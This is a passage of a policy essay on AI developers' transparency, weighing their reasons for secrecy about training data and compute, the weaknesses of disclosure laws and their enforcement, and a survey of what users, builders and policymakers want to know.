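Some developers cite the risk of misuse, as OpenAI did when it withheld the details of GPT-4. A full recipe might help someone build a dangerous model, but not knowing another model's parameter count is unlikely to stop a group that can afford thousands of chips. The argument is stronger for data filters, because a precise list of the hazardous documents a developer removed would help people find them. That is a good reason to show the list only to the AI Office or a trusted evaluator, and to publish the amount removed.

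Google is concerned that someone could plant harmful material in its training data. This is a good reason to withhold a list of websites that the company will crawl again, but it hardly applies to the number of tokens, the share of code in the data, or sources that attackers can easily guess, such as Common Crawl.

Developers seldom emphasise legal exposure, but it may matter most for training data. In its AB 2013 filing, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it says it uses under licence or as the law allows. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest filing can increase the risk of a copyright or privacy lawsuit. A company might rationally choose to break AB 2013, since the penalties are comparatively small.

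The legal argument explains the secrecy about training data but doesn't justify it to the people whose work the company used. Courts offer a compromise, since a US district court has allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use. An author with a pending claim may therefore see more than any of the laws above would allow. The argument also has no bearing on parameters, compute or the tokenizer, so a developer that cites it for those should have to explain the connection.

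### Whether disclosure achieves its purpose

Even a successful request may not help much. Shen and colleagues argue that data-transparency laws often require too little disclosure to achieve their stated purposes. An author checking whether a developer used a particular book, or someone checking whether a test problem was in the training data, needs a yes-or-no answer about that item, but the laws require only general descriptions. No current policy requires developers to answer such queries.

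A yes-or-no answer could still mislead, because a search for exact strings, like a decontamination filter, can miss paraphrases. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced a passage by assembling it from fragments, even though none of its short word sequences appeared in their training data. A developer could truthfully report no match even though its model had learned the content.

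The second problem is enforcement, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with American food labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Food regulators employ many scientists and can test a product in a laboratory. But most agencies that might check an AI developer's filing have few AI specialists, and they can't recover the training data from the model.

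Disclosure can also fail to change what companies do. When US law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, some producers added sesame to their food, since there was little penalty for declaring it. In AI, customers may have no better alternative, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

These criticisms are strongest for descriptions of data. Numbers such as parameter counts and compute are easier to check, at least for a regulator that receives several of them. At peak speed, the chips used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 could have performed about 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 21 days. The estimated 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would mean they ran at about 18% of that speed, which is plausible. If a developer reported the true chip-days but only a tenth of the true compute, the chips would appear to have run at under 2% of peak speed, and the regulator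 would have reason to ask why. A developer could falsify both numbers consistently, but it would then have to account for its electricity use, which the form also covers.

It also matters who can use the information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. This is partly because only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders.

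Smith and colleagues also asked how important 13 kinds of information were and whether people's AI tools provided them. Information about training data had one of the largest gaps between importance and availability in all three groups. The size of the gaps is hard to interpret, because the researchers subtracted the percentage who said the information was available from an importance rating on a different scale. They also left out people who didn't know whether it was available, which for training data was 112 of the 400 participants.

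The information people wanted also depended on the decision they faced. When judging a single answer, 56% of builders put at least one governance item, such as training data or an independent audit, among their three most useful. When choosing between models, 77% did. This supports giving business customers more detail than the general public, as the European rules do. It is weaker evidence about the facts that developers most often withhold, because the survey's 13 items did not include parameter counts, compute or decontamination.
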